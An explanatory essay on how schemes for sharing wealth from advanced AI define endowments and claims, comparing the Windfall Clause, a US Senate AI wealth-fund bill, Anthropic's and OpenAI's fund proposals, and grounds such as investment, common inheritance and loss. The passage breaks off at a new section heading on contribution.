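# Defining endowments for sharing the gains from advanced AI among persons and nations

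## What an endowment is in a scheme for sharing AI gains

Many proposals exist for sharing the wealth that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may create. Some would pay everybody a regular income, some would give everybody stock in AI companies, and some would send money or computing power to poorer countries. Each divides a fund, meaning the money, stock or other assets the scheme gives out, so each must specify what every person or nation will hold. In economics, an endowment is what somebody starts with. Endowments differ enormously between people and between nations, and much of the disagreement over sharing AI wealth is about whether the shares should take account of those differences.

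Suppose a fund pays out €20,000 a year and has only two people to pay, Ella and Kamal, both taken from an economics textbook, CORE Econ's *The rules of the game*. Ella is a medical technician who could work 1,750 hours a year but has found only a part-time job of 875 hours at €30 an hour. With a child grant of €2,000, her income is €28,250. Kamal inherited enough to start a business, now worth €8 million. The business brings him €480,000 a year and his skill as a manager another €120,000, so his income is €600,000.

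The most obvious way to share the fund equally is to give Ella and Kamal €10,000 each, which leaves Ella with €38,250 and Kamal with €610,000. Someone who wants them to end up with equal incomes would give Ella the whole €20,000, though closing the gap would take €571,750 a year. Someone who wants both incomes to grow at the same rate would give about €900 to Ella and €19,100 to Kamal. Each of these people can fairly describe their aim as equality, and they will misunderstand each other until they say what they want to equalise.

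### Starting position, assigned share and endowment

A starting position is the abilities, health, wealth and other resources that a person or nation has before the scheme gives anything. An assigned share is what the scheme gives. The endowment is the sum of the two, which is everything a person or nation has before making choices. Equal assigned shares produce equal endowments only if starting positions are also equal. If Ella and Kamal start far apart, paying them €10,000 each equalises their assigned shares but leaves their endowments almost as unequal as before.

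CORE Econ counts as part of a person's starting position anything that enables them to receive income: savings, land, machinery, patents, skills, experience, citizenship, a work visa, and race, gender or social class where these affect what the person earns. Something can count even if the person cannot sell it. On this view, Ella's starting position includes her entitlement to the child grant and her training, which the state subsidised.

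Philosophers often use "endowment" more narrowly. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a fair distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", according to a review of a book on his theory, *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000). Such a distribution may reflect people's choices to save more or take better-paid work, but not their luck in natural ability. "Endowment" here means roughly talent. Readers who apply this meaning to the economists' texts will misread them, because in the textbook's sense a university degree is part of an endowment even if getting it was entirely a matter of choice.

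A scheme that corrects for bad luck needs to distinguish people's starting positions from their circumstances, meaning the features that affect how they fare and for which nobody holds them responsible, such as talent or country of birth. Suppose two people each have €50,000 in the bank, but one inherited it and the other saved it over twenty years. They have the same starting position on paper but different circumstances, because the saver's money came from effort, meaning the choices for which people do hold each other responsible. A scheme that treats every difference in starting position as luck will in practice penalize people for saving.

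### What trade does with an endowment

The economists' usage belongs to the theory of exchange. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe an exchange economy by a set of individuals, their preferences over bundles of goods, and an initial allocation *e*, which assigns to each individual *i* the bundle *e(i)* that *i* owns before anybody trades. Given prices *p*, the individual can afford any bundle *x* that costs no more than the initial one is worth:

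*p·x ≤ p·e(i)*

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and a bundle of goods for each person, such that everybody has the best bundle they can afford and demand equals supply for every good.

A small market with two goods, hours of skilled work and units of computing power, shows how trade can benefit everyone without reducing the inequality in the value of what they own. A worker starts with 10 hours, and an owner starts with 10 hours and 20 units of computing power. Each person's satisfaction is the number of hours they have multiplied by the number of units. The equilibrium price is one hour for one unit, so the worker ends with 5 of each good and the owner with 15 of each. The worker's satisfaction rises from 0 to 25 and the owner's from 200 to 225. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that no other allocation could make one person better off than at an equilibrium without making someone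 else worse off. But the owner's bundle is still worth three times the worker's, because at equilibrium prices people leave the market with the same value they brought to it. Osborne and Rubinstein explicitly take the initial bundles as given and do not ask where they come from. Anyone designing a sharing scheme has to address that question, since the scheme's purpose is to change those bundles.

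If a fund then adds 20 units of computing power and gives 10 to each person, computing power becomes twice as plentiful as work, so an hour of work costs two units. In those units, the worker's holding is worth 30 and the owner's 50, a ratio of 3 to 5, up from 1 to 3. If a unit of computing power can instead do whatever an hour of work can do, people care only about the total of the two. The price then stays at one for one, the holdings are worth 20 and 40, and the gap narrows only to 1 to 2. Work keeps half of the total value in the first market, but its share falls from a half to a third in the second. The fund gave each person the same amount in both markets, so the difference comes entirely from changes in the value of what each person already held. CORE Econ gives a historical example of such a change, in which physical strength was a valuable endowment on a farm until machines took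 over the heavy work.

### Resources that can change hands and resources that cannot

Much of an endowment cannot be pooled and divided again the way computing power can. *Compensation and Responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006), a survey of the economic theory of unequal endowments, distinguishes external resources, which transfers can move, from internal resources, which they cannot. Money, land, stock and computing power are external, while talent, health, bodily characteristics and social background are internal. Regions and countries have equivalents of internal resources, such as climate, landscape, the make-up of the population and, over any short period, their industry.

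A fund can compensate for a shortage of internal resources only by providing more external resources. Sometimes the right amount is obvious. Fleurbaey and Maniquet mention racers who are supposed to carry equal weight. The organisers can't move body mass from one racer to another, but they can add weight to the lighter racer until the two are equal. Few cases have such a clear measure. Reasonable people disagree about how much money offsets chronic illness, or a landlocked and drought-prone territory, and the person with the illness may disagree with everyone else.

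Some cases near the boundary are hard to classify. Teaching can build skill, so internal resources are not fixed, but nobody can transfer ten years of Kamal's experience to Ella. A government can easily grant a visa, but the holder usually cannot pass it on. Osborne and Rubinstein leave information out of their model because many people can use it at once. A trained AI model is like information in this respect, since a thousand users can share one without any of them owning less of it. The chips that run it are different, because nobody else can use an hour of computing that one person has used. A scheme therefore has to divide the hardware and the profits, but it only has to decide who can use the AI model.

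### Why advanced AI raises the question

Most people's largest asset is an internal one, their capacity to work, and its wide spread has so far limited how unequal incomes could become. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that everyone has exactly one brain, while people can accumulate and inherit capital without limit. For the United States, they cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of listed stock, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. If AI comes to replace human work of all kinds, they expect income to shift from work to capital, which is much less evenly spread.

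Wages are evenly spread only in comparison with capital income. Milanovic (2025), an economist of inequality, puts the Gini coefficient of wages in rich countries at 0.55 to 0.6 when people with no wage are included. Capital income is far more unequal. About 59% of US households receive less than $100 of it per person a year, and Milanovic's rough estimate is that 85% of people worldwide have virtually none. Ella is typical in this respect. If pay for skilled work fell by half and returns on capital rose by half, her income would drop to €15,125 and Kamal's would rise to €780,000. The ratio between their incomes would go from about 21 to about 52, even though their possessions and skills had not changed.

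The shift is still a forecast. Labour's share of US income fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after staying between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). But the decline began before the AI boom (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026), and Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November 2026 that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers. The main reason to settle definitions now is therefore the effect AI might have on Ella's wage in future, much more than any effect so far.

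### Rules for dividing, and two meanings of "compensation"

There are several alternative rules for turning starting positions into assigned shares. Equal division gives everybody the same amount. Loss compensation pays people whom a change has made worse off, such as workers whose jobs AI has taken. Under the compensation principle, people who make the same effort should end up equally well off, whatever their circumstances. Equal opportunity gives everybody the same range of possible results and lets their choices determine where in that range they end up. Maximin selects the arrangement that makes the worst-off position as good as possible.

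Loss compensation and the compensation principle can give the same money to people at opposite ends of the income scale. Suppose AI has already cost Ella €5,000 a year in lost hours and Kamal €15,000 in lost profit, and the incomes given earlier are what they have left. Loss compensation then pays Ella €5,000 and Kamal €15,000, which uses up the €20,000 fund. The compensation principle gives Ella all €20,000, provided that her short hours count as bad luck in the job market and not as a choice. Loss compensation tends to restore whatever inequality existed before AI arrived because it compares each person with their own past, while the compensation principle compares people with one another. Somebody whose disability has always kept them out of work has lost nothing to AI and so has no claim under loss compensation, but may have the strongest claim of anyone under the compensation principle.

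The two also require different evidence. To pay for a loss, an administrator must establish that AI caused it, and if Barr is right about displacement, a fund restricted to losses would have few people to pay now. Under the compensation principle, nobody has to show that AI caused a disadvantage, but someone must judge which of a person's disadvantages are their own doing, and it may well be harder to agree on that.

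Economists also use "compensation" in more than one sense. Fleurbaey and Maniquet warn in a footnote that their principle of compensation is distinct from the Kaldor-Hicks "Compensation Principle", which concerns whether one group's gains make up for the losses of the rest. Writers on AI switch between meanings more freely. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) mention universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, as a way to help compensate for jobs lost to automation. But people who have lost nothing receive the same payment, so its form is equal division, whatever its motive. They also write of compensation for the human labour and creativity that AI systems draw on, which is payment for a contribution. A contribution may be a good ground for a claim, but the person paid for it need not have suffered a loss or a disadvantage.

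### The designer's decisions in order

Principles of distributive justice differ over who should receive a share and on what basis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains. A scheme for sharing AI wealth has to settle both questions and several others. In the order below, each decision narrows the options for later ones.

1. What to share. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, separate the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Agreeing to share "equitably" does not settle the matter, since the word fixes neither the fund nor anybody's part of it.

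2. Who has a claim, and on what ground. Candidates include citizens, residents, all human beings, displaced workers, and the people whose writing and pictures went into training the models.

3. What form the share takes: money, stock or computing power. CORE Econ calls policies that change what people own, or what it is worth, predistribution, and calls taxes and transfers that change their final income redistribution. A gift of stock belongs under the first heading and a tax-funded cash payment under the second. Either can be an assigned share.

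4. Whether shares are equal. Equal division has the attraction that nobody can prefer another person's share to their own. The trouble starts when the people who receive these shares differ in ability, because no payment can divide ability.

5. What to compensate for. The designer has to draw a line between circumstances and effort, and then decide whether people with the same circumstances should get the same transfer however hard they work.

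6. How far the worst off come first. Maximin gives them complete priority, even when a tiny gain for them costs everybody else a great deal. Weaker rules put a limit on that price.

7. How to treat nations. A rule that seems fair between persons can give strange results between countries, which differ in population and contain rich and poor people of their own.

8. How to measure starting positions. This comes last because the earlier answers determine what there is to measure. Equal division among persons requires a list of names and little else. A scheme that makes up for differences in talent needs some measure of talent, and the people whom it measures will know that a low score pays.

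## Fixing what is shared: what current proposals define and leave open

People who design schemes for sharing AI wealth have written far more about how to fund them than about who gets what. Four proposals show this to different degrees. Under the Windfall Clause of 2020, AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give citizens a stake in growth from AI. A US Senate bill of June 2026, S. 4825, would put half the stock of large AI companies into a public fund. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund made up of its own stock. The Windfall Clause, the bill and Anthropic's fund have precise rules for what companies put in, but none of the three fixes what any one person would get.

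### What companies would put in

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a binding contract that an AI company signs voluntarily. The company promises to donate part of its yearly pre-tax profit if that profit becomes very large relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper treats 1% of gross world product as roughly the point where a profit becomes a windfall. In its illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profit up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

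"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is projected to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would pay nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2,412 billion ($24 billion) and 20% on the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. The report found no company in history whose profits would have reached the 20% bracket, and it placed only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, in the 1% bracket. Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profits were about 0.06% of gross world product.

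The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced as S. 4825, would take stock instead of profit. Any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year would have to issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury held half of its stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and a 10% owner would then own 5%. Whenever the company issued more stock to anyone else, it would have to issue the same amount to the Treasury, so the public half could not shrink.

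Anthropic's fund is the only one of the four that exists. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and it has since handed them over. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report on the final prospectus for the company's stock market listing, puts the contribution at 846,840,960 non-voting shares, worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83. Stockholders have presumably approved the contribution, since their approval was a condition, but neither that report nor Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), a *Fortune* article on the company's giving, mentions a vote.

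Anthropic's board may also, but does not have to, add up to 2% of the company's stock each time the share price rises by half. The first milestone is $124.50 and the next is $186.75. The price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and the average close over the last ten days before the contribution must also be above it.

### What would come out, and for whom

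Under S. 4825, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs. The amount would depend on the price of the stock. If the fund's holdings were worth $7 trillion, 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million US residents. That is close to the $1,000 that Alaska paid each eligible resident from its oil fund in 2025.

Nobody would have a right to that $1,020, though. The bill lists direct payments to the American people alongside health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, all "in such manner as Congress may provide". A later Congress could comply by sending everyone a cheque or by spending the whole sum on hospitals. It could also spend nothing, because the bill only authorises the spending and Congress would still have to vote for the money. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January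 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

The fund may also lack the cash for its payouts. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell its stock, which leaves dividends as the obvious source of money. If the companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, a $7 trillion fund would receive $70 billion, or about $204 per resident. To pay the other $816 of a $1,020 payout, the managers would have to choose to sell stock, and a fund that does so every year may gradually lose its half ownership of the companies.

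Anthropic has not specified its recipients. It writes that it "might explore" large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to "specific populations", and the only example of need it gives is that of workers whose jobs AI makes insecure. It has announced no timetable for payouts. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic's board decides who gets money until it approves separate rules for running the fund. After that, four managers decide: the chief executive Dario Amodei, the president Daniela Amodei, the co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that elects most of the company's directors.

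A company that signed the Windfall Clause would pay a "distributor", a separate body that passes the money on. O'Keefe and colleagues want the method of distribution to be philanthropically effective, protected from improper influence, politically legitimate and agreed to by the AI companies. They sketch three systems but endorse none, and call designing a real one a significant undertaking. Their aims could lead to very different lists of recipients. A philanthropist who wants each dollar to do the most good would probably send most of the money to the poorest countries, while voters in the company's home country may consider the distribution legitimate only if they receive a good part of it.

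OpenAI's proposal is the clearest about recipients. In a sentence that the bill's backers quote with approval, OpenAI describes a fund that gives "every citizen – including those not invested in financial markets" a stake in AI-driven growth. This defines who the recipients are, at least within one country, but leaves open what they receive. A "stake" could be a block of stock or a yearly payment, and some citizens' stakes could be larger than others'. OpenAI presents the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory", so it may be unfair to expect more precision.

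The table shows how much depends on the missing rule. It divides one year's money from each fund that has a formula equally within three different groups. The Anthropic figures assume that the fund pays out 5% a year of its value on 23 November 2026 and that the money stays in the United States. The table also assumes a world population of 10 billion in 2060, and it assumes 100 million displaced workers worldwide for the Windfall Clause and 10 million in the United States for the other two funds.

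| One year's money | Everyone | The poorest fifth | Displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, 2060 example: $488 billion | $49 | $244 | $4,881 |
| S. 4825, with $7 trillion in stock: $350 billion | $1,020 | $5,102 | $35,000 |
| Anthropic's fund: $3.7 billion | $11 | $54 | $371 |

Under the bill, the same fund could pay a displaced worker a modest salary or enough for a few months' groceries, depending on what later Congresses decide.

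### Profits, stock value or total gain

The size of a fund depends first on what its designers measure. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $20 billion a year and its stock is worth $1 trillion. Its customers get $130 billion a year more in value from its systems than they pay. People whose jobs the systems take over lose $50 billion a year in wages.

Three different funds could all be described as sharing a tenth of the benefits of AI. The first takes 10% of profit and gets $2 billion a year. The second takes 10% of the stock, a holding worth $100 billion, and has $5 billion to give each year if it pays out 5%. The third aims for 10% of the total gain, meaning the profit plus what the customers gain, and needs $15 billion.

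Profit is useful as a measure because companies already report it and accountants already check it, but it can stay low for years while a company becomes extremely valuable. Gross world product is above $100 trillion, so payments under the Windfall Clause would start only when a company's yearly profit passed $100 billion. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.2 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would have owed nothing for that period even if all its revenue had been profit, yet 5% of its stock was worth about $70 billion by November.

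Stock is worth so much, and its value can change very fast, because its price includes the profits that investors expect in future. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. At those prices, the fund's holding fell from $94 billion to $74 billion in three trading days, though no shares were withdrawn. S. 4825 would limit the effect of such swings by averaging the fund's value over the month-ends of the year. If the stock lost half its value at one month-end and recovered by the next, the year's payout would fall by only about 4%. If a company's stock does not trade, the Treasury would have to rely on the latest private sale or an appraisal, and the resulting value would be easier to dispute.

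Total gain is closest to what most people mean by the benefits of AI, but it does not appear in any company's accounts. Economists have to estimate how much more than the actual price customers would have paid for a service, and these estimates vary a great deal. The AI company also could not supply the money alone. In the example, $15 billion is three quarters of its profit, so the designers would have to tax the customers as well.

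The size of an endowment also depends on which promises are counted. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. That figure includes the 5% fund, the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their own stock, and donations that employees pledge and the company matches. The founders' pledges are the largest item, about $112 billion at the offer price, and Canelakes points out that the company's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Counting the 20% instead of the 5% makes the fund four times as large, but the founders are free to keep much of the difference.

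### Whose gains count, and whose losses

S. 4825 defines the AI industry to include data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, and companies that develop or sell models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Some companies with other lines of business would first have to split off their AI business, and the Treasury would then take half of that part only. The definition excludes a bank that replaces its clerks with an AI system, however much the bank saves. If competition between AI companies keeps their prices low, most of the gain will go to users like the bank, and the fund will receive no share of it.

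The Windfall Clause could apply to such a bank if the bank signed it, because O'Keefe and colleagues include companies that use AI as well as those that build it. Their formula counts all of a company's profit, which avoids the hard task of working out which part came from AI but charges the company for profits that may owe little to AI. OpenAI's phrase "AI-driven economic growth" seems to cover the whole economy. Anyone who took it literally would have to separate growth due to AI from growth that would have happened anyway.

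None of the formulas in the three detailed schemes subtracts other people's losses. Suppose an employer replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year with an AI system that costs $10,000. If we ignore the cost of running the system, the employer gains $40,000 and the AI company gains $10,000, for a total of $50,000 before losses. But the worker has lost $50,000, so the economy as a whole gains nothing until the worker finds something else of value to do. If the worker takes a new job at $30,000, the net gain is $30,000. A designer who measures gains before losses will therefore count money that has moved from one person to another as new wealth.

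For the company with the $20 billion profit, subtracting the $50 billion in lost wages reduces the total gain from $150 billion to $100 billion, and a tenth of it from $15 billion to $10 billion. A fund based on the gain after losses would thus shrink when more people need it. It may be better to base the fund on the gain before losses and pay loss compensation out of it first. If displaced American workers had lost $100 billion, S. 4825's $350 billion would then leave $250 billion for everybody, or $729 each. Paying compensation first favours people who had good jobs to lose, and the bill neither requires nor rules it out.

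People outside the group that a fund serves can also lose out because of AI. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI may stop poorer countries from developing by industrialising with cheap labour, as such countries have in the past. A garment worker in Bangladesh who lost a job to AI would have no claim on a fund for US residents.

### A fixed sum or a share that grows

The simplest fund is a fixed amount of money. Anthropic has also committed a fixed sum, $200 million, to studying and addressing AI's effects on work. A fixed sum is easy to check and budget for, but it can be far too small if AI becomes as profitable as some people expect. A fixed percentage, such as the half of all stock in S. 4825, grows with the companies. Under the Windfall Clause and Anthropic's fund, the percentage itself increases.

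Under Anthropic's rule, the fund grows quickly at first. If the board adds the full 2% at each of the first two milestones, the fund will own nearly 9% of a company worth 2.25 times its value at the offer price. The fund's stake will be worth about $285 billion, four times its starting value. The percentage rises slowly after that, because each milestone is 50% higher than the one before. After five milestones, the share price would be about $630 and the fund would own about 14%.

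A share that rises with profit can give companies a reason to stop growing, or to pretend that they have. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore require that a company always keep more when it earns more, and their brackets ensure this. Suppose they had instead asked for 20% of all profit once profit passed 1% of gross world product. With gross world product at $100 trillion, a company that earned $999 billion would keep $990 billion, while one that earned $1,001 billion would keep $801 billion and would be better off earning less. Under the brackets, the second company keeps $992 billion.

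S. 4825 has such a jump. A company with $199 million in AI revenue owes nothing, while one with $201 million must issue enough new stock to give the Treasury half. If founders own all of a $2 billion company, the last $2 million of sales costs them $1 billion. The jump will not affect the large AI companies, which are far above the threshold. Smaller ones would have a strong reason to hold back sales or sell themselves to a foreign buyer. The drafters could remove much of the problem by raising the public share in steps. Anthropic's rule also has jumps, but they are small. A stockholder whose shares have gained 50% gives up about 2% of their value when the board adds stock to the fund.

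### The objection that the Windfall Clause acts too late

A fund with a high threshold collects little until a few companies are already enormously rich. In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning make this their main criticism of the Windfall Clause. They argue that a company whose profits exceed 1% of world output would have great political power and could get out of the contract or ignore it. They would rather spread ownership, computing power and skills early, so that the extreme inequality does not arise.

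They support the point with a wrong figure, that a company with profits of 10% of gross world product would give away about 1.81% of those profits. Under the brackets, it would give away 1.81% of gross world product, which is about 18% of its profits. Their argument still holds, because the company keeps 82% and its owners still control it. The early payments are also small. If gross world product is $100 trillion, a company that earns 1% of it, or $1 trillion, pays $9 billion.

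O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that companies should sign now, while nobody knows which of them, if any, will make a windfall. A promise that will probably never cost anything is easy to make, and people negotiate more fairly before some are rich and others resentful. They included the small early payments so that a company that has paid for years will find it harder to claim in court that it never meant to be bound, and so that the distributor will have had practice at giving money away. They also present the clause as one measure among many and support government action alongside it.

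This addresses fairly well the worry that companies would escape the contract on legal grounds. It does much less about political power, since a company strong enough to defy governments would have little reason to fear a breach-of-contract suit. CIP's essay also raises the opposite possibility, that governments would intervene long before the clause paid much. The US government broke up the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenue was about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing the clause might make governments less likely to tax a company heavily or seize it. They count this as a reason for companies to sign, but anyone who shares Huang and Manning's concern would see it as a drawback, because it would protect the concentration of wealth that they want to prevent.

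Funds that hold stock can start earlier. Anthropic's fund already has its shares, and S. 4825 would apply at $200 million in revenue. Only the bill would also shift control, because a seven-member commission would vote the public shares, while the shares in Anthropic's fund have no vote. Lower thresholds would let the Windfall Clause start earlier too, but fewer companies would sign, because those that did would then have to pay while their rivals paid nothing.

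## Deciding who has a claim and on what ground

Who has a claim on what is shared depends mostly on the reason for sharing it, and writers on AI wealth give four reasons. People may have a claim because they bought part of an AI company, because they are heirs to something the company uses, because their work went into its models, or because AI has made them worse off.

These grounds can give the same two people very different shares. In the earlier example, the recipients of a €20,000 fund are Ella, a medical technician who has lost €5,000 a year to AI, and Kamal, a business owner who has lost €15,000 a year. Suppose that Ella has €1,000 of AI stock and Kamal has €99,000. Suppose also that both have published writing that was used to train the models, and that Ella's guides to laboratory technique improved them three times as much as Kamal's articles on management.

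| Ground | Rule for dividing €20,000 | Ella | Kamal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | In proportion to stock bought | €200 | €19,800 |
| Common inheritance | Equally | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Contribution | In proportion to the value of their work to the models | €15,000 | €5,000 |
| Loss | In proportion to income lost | €5,000 | €15,000 |

None of these rules depends on need. Ella gets less than Kamal on two of the grounds, although her income is about a twentieth of his. A designer who wants to favour her because she is poorer needs a further reason, such as the compensation principle.

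### Investment: people own what they buy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes to keep AI development in companies and let the whole world buy their stock. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) In the version he describes most fully, a single US company leads the field. In another, which is closer to the present situation, several companies compete. He does not choose between the two versions.

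All shares in the company would carry a right to profits, but some would carry many more votes than others. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, 1 vote for a class A share, 10 for class B and 1,000 for class C. Anybody in the world could buy class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders might receive some of class C. With these figures, if class C made up 1% of the stock and class A the rest, the holders of class C would have 91% of the votes and 1% of the profits. Foreign governments could buy stock too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell, and the company would put some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

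Bostrom's main argument for this design is that property rights already work. Courts and investors have long experience of enforcing them, while a new body created for AGI would have none. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the arrangement, and a rival state could buy into the leading company instead of racing against it. These are good reasons to expect shareholders to keep what they bought, but they don't show that the people who can afford shares are the ones who ought to benefit.

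Bostrom compares the fairness of his open investment model with that of a US government project in which every American has an equal stake. The US project would leave out 95.8% of the world's people, giving it a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. This estimate assumes that people would hold AI stock in the same pattern as stock in general, which seems optimistic when founders and early investors own so much of the AI stock. A prosperous German does better under open investment and a poor American does better under the national project, but a poor Bangladeshi with no savings gets nothing directly from either.

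Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy stock on their behalf, and taxes on the profits would pay for public services in many countries. Helping displaced workers would mostly be the responsibility of governments.

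The more basic difficulty is that open investment assigns no one a share. People buy stock with what they already own, and if the price is fair, they get an asset worth what they paid, so their endowments are no larger than before. They gain only if the stock later does better than the market expected, and then in proportion to what they could invest. Suppose Kamal invests €400,000, a twentieth of the value of his business, and Ella invests €1,000 of savings. If the price triples, he gains €800,000 and she gains €2,000. As a way of sharing AI companies' wealth, open investment reproduces the distribution that existed when people bought, though it may be a good way to govern the companies.

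### Common inheritance: from land to knowledge

In *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet from the 1790s, the revolutionary writer Thomas Paine argued that people who had bought nothing were still owed money, because the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. Farmers improved the land, and since nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, they came to own both. Paine thought they were entitled only to the improvement and so owed the community a ground-rent for the land itself. He wanted to use this rent to pay every person £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. Rich and poor would both receive the money because it replaced an inheritance that all of them had lost.

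Paine proposed to collect the ground-rent when property changed hands at death. He valued England's property at £1,300 million and assumed that all of it passed to new owners once every thirty years, so about £43.3 million changed hands each year. He estimated that a tenth of this, £4.3 million, was due to nature, which fits his remark that cultivation had made the land ten times as valuable. He added another tenth on property that went to distant relatives or strangers, which brought the fund to almost £5.7 million, but he justified this addition by society's claim as an heir, not by the ground-rent.

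In *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, the political philosopher Hillel Steiner (2009) extends the argument to the whole world. He borrows John Locke's condition that people may take natural resources only if they leave "enough and as good" for others. Once every resource has an owner, nobody can meet this condition by leaving enough for others, so owners must instead pay the value of their resources into a fund, ultimately a global one, in which everyone has an equal share. Steiner sees this payment as redress for having taken too much. He prefers a single grant of capital to a regular income because people can then decide when to spend it and what risks to take.

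Common ownership does not necessarily mean equal shares. *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* argues that countries owe a global fund for the natural resources they have taken, but it is divided on how to share the fund out. On one view, everybody should get the same amount, so a country that has taken only its share per head pays nothing on balance. On the other, the fund should give people effectively equal opportunities for a good life, so somebody born with a serious disability could receive much more than others.

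Supporters of a public stake in AI treat human knowledge as, like land, a shared inheritance. AI companies trained their models on what people had written, drawn and recorded over centuries, so supporters argue that everyone is an heir to the result. The comparison is attractive but has two weak points.

First, knowledge is not scarce in the way that land is. Fencing a field keeps other people out, but training a model on a chemistry textbook leaves the textbook available to everyone else. Steiner's condition of leaving enough and as good for others therefore seems to hold for knowledge. It fails for the sites, minerals and water that data centres use, so his argument would apply to those directly, but they account for only part of an AI company's value. A defender of the inheritance ground could reply that AI companies are taking something else that is scarce, the income people used to earn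 from what they know. That may be true, but the claim would then rest on loss rather than inheritance.

Second, Paine's argument covers only the unimproved part. S. 4825 would take half the stock of the large AI companies. That half is worth about $7 trillion, so all of it is worth about $14 trillion. If the common part were a tenth, as with Paine's land, the fund would hold $1.4 trillion and could pay out $70 billion a year at 5%, a fifth of the payout envisaged in the bill. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of an AI company's value comes from the knowledge it used rather than from its engineers, chips and management. The bill's figure of one half therefore needs some other defence, such as the value of giving the public control.

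### Why an inheritance from humanity would stop at a border

Senator Sanders presented the idea of the bill to the Senate by saying that AI draws on the knowledge of humanity and that "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity", according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. The U.S. Senate summary of the bill also traces AI wealth to "our collective human output", but suggests a direct payment to "everyone in America". If contributing to that output is the ground for the payment, the bill leaves out about 96% of the people with a claim, because they live outside the United States.

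Dividing the $350 billion a year equally among 8.2 billion people would give each person about $43, compared with $1,020 each if only US residents shared it. While $43 is trivial to most Americans, it is two weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

One defence of limiting the fund to Americans is that Congress can tax American companies but cannot run a welfare system for the world. This explains who can collect the money more than who should get it, since Congress could send some of it abroad. A better defence is that Americans contributed to the companies' success, because their taxes paid for research and their courts and power grids support the companies. This contribution probably justifies some extra share for Americans, but hardly the whole fund. Another possibility is that each country should share the profits of its own AI companies among its own people. Most countries have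 no large AI companies, so their people would get little, even though their writing also went into the training data.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sanders's Senate office, avoids the problem by stating the principle more vaguely. It says the public should share in the wealth that a public resource generates, and readers can take "the public" to mean whichever group they like. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from RadicalxChange, a group that designs new forms of ownership, acknowledges the problem more openly. It reports that when supporters of public ownership met to discuss the idea, one recurring tension was the mismatch between a national dividend and something that global society built.

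A designer who accepts both kinds of claim could split the fund between them. If half of the $350 billion went to the world and half to US residents, each American would get about $530 and everybody else $21. The proportions would be open to dispute, but at least both reasons would then have some effect on the payments. (Whether such money should go to people directly or to their governments is a question for the division among nations.)

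### Contribution: paying for data and creative work

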